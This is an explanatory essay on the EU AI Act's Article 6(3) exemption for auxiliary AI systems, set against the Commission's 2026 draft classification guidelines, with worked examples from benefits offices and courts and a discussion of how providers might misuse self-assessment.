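Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) summarises the many duties that high-risk status brings. The *provider*, generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must manage its risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, assess and declare its conformity with the Act, and register it in an EU database. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must manage the risks of using it, for example by telling people about the AI and assigning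 competent staff to oversee it. An agency can become a provider just by using a general-purpose language model for a high-risk purpose.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only auxiliary work. It has four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May, interpret them with examples on both sides of the line:

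| What the system does | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts visa documents into fixed folders | Labels them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Proofreads a judge's draft | Offers a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns or deviations in past decisions | Compares completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
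| Prepares an assessment | Points an official to the relevant law | Recommends a result in the case |

A provider whose system meets one of the conditions doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low, but a system that meets none of them stays high-risk even if it is harmless. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants them read in light of the Article's general requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, explains that a system meeting this requirement does not affect the substance of decision-making, and thereby its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides.

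Under this legal test, the provider judges a system's influence in advance from its intended task, whereas trials measure influence afterwards by the number of decisions that changed.

### Sorting, polishing, comparing and preparing

A narrow procedural task changes how information is arranged without judging it. The visa tool may scan each file, convert it to text, put items in folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by value or suggests what to do next. The reason is that an official with forty documents will probably start with the ones marked "useful" and may never open the rest. A tool that flags incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant can still count as procedural.

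A tool that improves human work is exempt only if someone has already finished the work and reached a result. The tool may make the result clearer, but may not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A tool that proofreads a judgment easily meets this test. In a harder case, the Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has missed, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. The judge may still change her mind after reading the list, so an exempt tool can affect who wins.

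Tools that detect patterns may have a more substantial role. An agency could run one on last year's eligibility checks and learn that one office refuses carers more often than the others. The officials must have completed their assessments first, and the tool may only compare them with earlier decisions. It may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. If an official then reconsiders a case, she must weigh the original evidence as well as the tool's output, so the tool must explain the discrepancy and not just flag it.

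Preparatory work comes before the assessment. It includes indexing, searching, and giving an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. The Commission's examples of chatbots in benefits offices show that a small difference in what a system does can determine whether it is exempt or high-risk. A chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about this applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

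The exemption is more doubtful for summaries. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits, because she must review the relevant information in the reports herself. But a summary selects what matters, and if it leaves out the one sentence about a relapse, she has no particular reason to look for it. The Commission is more cautious about courts, where it considers that summarising or selecting the key arguments from a transcript could make a tool high-risk. Selection seems to matter no less in a decision about health benefits.

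### Profiling removes the exemption

A system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets a condition for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The evaluation must include some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that scores shipments by their route and payment method does not profile people, because it evaluates the goods.

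Amsterdam's Smart Check, Austria's jobseeker model and SCHUFA's credit score would all fail this test, since each estimates how a particular person will probably behave or fare. A European counterpart of nH Predict would also fail if a public health service used it to decide on nursing care. But the listed use for private insurers covers only risk assessment and pricing, so a model that only estimates when to discharge patients might fall outside the list.

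The Polish jobseeker score also evaluated people, but officials wrote its rules by hand, so it was probably not an AI system as the Act defines one. A similar program today could fall outside these duties and do the same harm.

The profiling rule protects officials too. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent recruitment decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. An AI tool that an agency uses to find caseworkers who never override a score might lose the exemption for the same reason.

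### A human reviewer does not change the classification

Many organisations in the earlier cases defended a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission rejects this as a reason for treating a system as low-risk. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. A tool that recommends refusing a claim is high-risk no matter how long the official spends reviewing the file.

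This differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, under which careful review can take a bank's refusal outside the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act applies earlier, because a provider has to classify a system before selling it or putting it into service, when nobody knows how the reviewers will behave. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular if that oversight removed the high-risk status.

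Paragraph 71 leaves human involvement a smaller role, as possible evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished work. This evidence matters a lot in the Commission's examples from benefits offices. The chatbot that supplies facts is exempt partly because the case handler must review them. A tool that transcribes and summarises an interview is exempt insofar as the case handler was in the room and can check the summary.

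Human review therefore cannot exempt a tool that evaluates the case, but a simpler tool may lose its exemption without that review. The test's weakness is that a provider can write the review into the instructions without knowing whether anyone has time to do it. Polish counsellors, for example, had the right to correct a profile, but their interviews lasted about five minutes.

### Judging the parts together

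Paragraph 75 of the draft prevents a provider from avoiding the rules for a high-risk system by dividing it into modules that each look harmless. When several AI systems work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and a module loses any exemption it would have on its own. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

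Under paragraph 76, a linked module can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. Paragraph 90 repeats this warning about a module that meets one of the four conditions but is part of a larger system.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of examples from the draft, applies this to a tool for judges who handle many similar cases. The tool has three functions:

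| Function | On its own | Joined to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts facts from the claim and groups similar cases | Preparatory, so it could be exempt | High-risk |
| Finds similar past decisions and patterns in their reasoning | Probably high-risk if it selects them by analysing the facts | High-risk |
| Suggests text for the decision, based on earlier outcomes | High-risk | High-risk |

The Commission explicitly states the status of only two entries, the extraction function on its own and the whole tool. The other two follow from its examples of precedent search and draft judgments.

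Suppose 400 passengers sue an airline over delayed flights. The extraction function records the length of each delay and the cause the airline gave. Used alone, it gives the judge a list that she can compare with the claims. Now suppose that it records "technical fault" where the airline wrote "bird strike", and that the two causes lead to different results. In the joined system, the search finds precedents about technical faults, and the last function uses them to draft an award. The judge receives a well-argued draft that starts from a wrong fact. The same mistake influences the judgment much more in the joined system than when the extraction function is used alone.

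Combining extraction with another function does not always make it high-risk. If the court added only a keyword search, both functions could remain exempt because neither would assess the case. The position is less clear if the court buys extraction and drafting tools from different companies, since the extraction company may not know that the drafting tool exists. The draft refers to components configured for a listed use, which suggests that the relevant party is whoever combined them, and this may be the court.

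### An extraction model in front of a rule engine

The rent agency could use a language model to copy wages, rent and household size from applicants' documents, and a rule engine to calculate the benefit. In this version, no official looks at an ordinary claim.

The engine itself is probably not an AI system. The Act's definition requires a machine to infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets it. An engine that only applies rules written by people does not make this kind of inference. Its status is less certain if a language model drafted the rules.

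The language model is an AI system, and its use is a listed one because the agency needs the facts it extracts to evaluate eligibility. The provider has a good argument for the exemption because Recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and copying a wage from a payslip into a field does that.

But this model exists to feed the engine, and under paragraph 76 a module is not exempt if it feeds outputs with a material influence on the case. The Commission gives four examples of exempt tools in benefits offices. In three of them, a case handler reviews the material or can check it, but nobody does so in the rent system. The fourth is a translation tool, which the Commission exempts because translating an application is unavoidable but not decisive. Extraction is also unavoidable, but it is far more decisive because the engine relies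 only on the extracted facts.

It is also unclear from the wording whether the two programs count as one system. Paragraph 75 covers several *AI systems* that form a larger one. If the engine is not an AI system, the agency can argue that there is only one AI system, so the paragraph does not apply. Paragraph 90 is broader, because it removes the exemption from an AI system that is part of a "complex system" and does not require the other parts to be AI. The rule is meant to prevent circumvention by design, which favours the broader reading.

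The phrase "materially influence" is also hard to apply. When the model correctly copies a wage of 1,840, the engine produces the same result as if a clerk had typed the number, so the model has added nothing of substance. When it instead records the payslip's total of 1,940, that error alone causes the refusal. The Commission classifies systems by their intended task, and misreadings are not intended, so the error rate is irrelevant on that approach. But under Recital 53, the output of a preparatory task should also pose very little risk to the assessment that follows, and even rare misreadings can add up to wrong decisions in several claims out of a hundred.

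Some fields would fail the test in any case. For example, entering "yes" under "lives with a partner" requires judging the evidence, which is more than a procedural task, so it is safer to leave that field to an official.

Using an engine for the decision also rules out two of the four exemptions. The exemptions for improving finished work and for comparing decisions with earlier ones both require a completed human assessment, and an engine's calculation is not one. Suppose a second model compares every refusal with the payslip and notices the travel refund. This model could be exempt for improving human work if officials made the decisions, but that exemption is unavailable when an engine makes them, even though the claimant needs the check at least as much.

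If the agency wants to be cautious, it can treat the whole arrangement as high-risk. It could instead have an official confirm the facts before the engine runs, which would bring the model closer to the Commission's exempt examples. But this would take up much of the time the system saves, and a hurried confirmation would be weak evidence of review.

The other tasks in the rent claim are mostly easier to classify:

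| Task | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Choosing which official should assess the claim | Outside the listed use |
| Moving some claims ahead of others on the basis of an eligibility assessment | High-risk |
| Estimating the chance that something is wrong | High-risk |
| Recommending that the agency grant the claim | High-risk |
| Drafting the letter after an official has decided | Probably exempt |
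| Checking an official's decision against the file | Exempt if it only points out errors and gaps |
| Proposing a rule change after a year of appeals | Doubtful |

The Commission includes fraud flags because they expose a claim to scrutiny, delay and possible refusal, even when a case handler then takes over. Under its reading, an EU agency could not defend a selection model by arguing that the model only chooses which files to review.

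It is unclear whether the last task falls within the listed use. The model evaluates no particular applicant, which suggests that the task falls outside it, but if the agency adopts the rule the model proposes, that rule will decide thousands of claims. The exemption for detecting patterns would not apply, because it does not allow a tool to derive new criteria from old decisions.

### Duties that remain

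The provider of an exempt system has none of the high-risk duties, but must document why the system is exempt before selling it or putting it into service. According to the European Commission, this self-assessment should describe the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in the EU database. The Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to check for the exemption there.

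An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the registration duty but deletes two of the items providers must enter. Its preamble still describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can request the full self-assessment.

If an authority finds that a system is high-risk after all, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to get around those rules, but an honest mistake need not lead to a fine. The maximum fine of 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover applies to banned practices such as social scoring, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

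A disclaimer does not protect a company whose marketing contradicts it. If a firm advertises a general document tool to benefits agencies as a way to assess claims, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not keep the tool out of the high-risk category.

### The new dates and the unfinished guidelines

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending Regulation moved them to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 6 was also postponed, so the exemption and its self-assessment start on the new dates.

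Systems already in use before the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. If the rent agency launched a high-risk system in November 2027, it would have almost three years to comply. A private lender could keep using an older credit model indefinitely, as long as its design did not change significantly.

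The guidelines are also late. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, and later extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission published other guidelines on 12 November, but these concern the labelling of chatbots and AI-generated content, as Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) shows.

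The examples could therefore still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Self-assessment and evasion

One objection to Article 6(3) is that providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, even though they save money by claiming it. No authority has to approve the claim before the system goes into use.

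Some invented figures show how strong the temptation could be. Suppose compliance costs 200,000 euros and authorities examine 5 per cent of exempt systems. A provider caught evading the rules pays for compliance after all, plus a fine F. Evasion costs more than compliance, on average, only if

0.05 × (200,000 + F) > 200,000

which requires a fine of more than 3.8 million euros. If authorities examined a quarter of the systems, a fine of just over 600,000 would be enough. The database helps here, because authorities can use it to find every provider that claims the exemption for benefits or credit and concentrate on those.

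The duty to register helps much less against a provider who denies that its system belongs to a listed use, because the duty applies only when a system falls within a listed use and its provider claims the exemption. A company could describe its product as a tool that only tells an agency which official should assess a claim, a use the Commission places outside the list. If the tool also sent weak claims to a slower queue, the database would have no record of this. A provider determined to evade the rules would probably choose this route.

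Providers can also fill the self-assessment with assertions, because the Commission asks only for descriptions and reasons. They do not have to measure how often the model's output changes a decision. The rent agency could measure this by having officials re-read a sample of files without the model, and an authority could then use the figure to test the claim that the model has no material influence.

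### The burden on harmless tools

The opposite objection is that a narrow reading discourages useful tools. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tests, checking files for contradictions worked much better than checking them for missing facts. Under the draft, a tool that flags incomplete forms can be exempt, while one that flags inaccuracies in benefit applications for further investigation is high-risk. An agency that wanted to avoid paperwork might therefore keep only the less effective check for missing facts.

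The reason for the difference is that a file sent to an investigator may wait for weeks, and some groups may be flagged more often than others. An agency could reduce these risks by asking the applicant about the contradiction, such as which of two household sizes is right. The tool would then resemble the exempt check for incomplete forms, though the draft doesn't cover this version.

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* credits the Commission with resisting pressure to read the high-risk category broadly. Its main example is smart-home appliances, most of which stay outside the category. For benefits and courts, however, the Commission's narrow view of the exemption brings more systems into the category.

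The burden is easiest to justify where a model's output goes straight into a payment decision. High-risk status does not ban such a system, and an agency that pays people's rent should test and document it anyway. The full duties would be excessive for a small company that sells translation or proofreading software, but the draft already exempts these tools if the company writes an assessment and registers them in a database.

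Evasion is the more serious problem, because the people it harms are unlikely to discover it. A claimant refused over a travel refund cannot use Article 6 to demand the provider's self-assessment. Her best chance may be a public body that enforces equality law or other fundamental rights, because such a body can obtain documents from the market surveillance authority when it needs them for its work.
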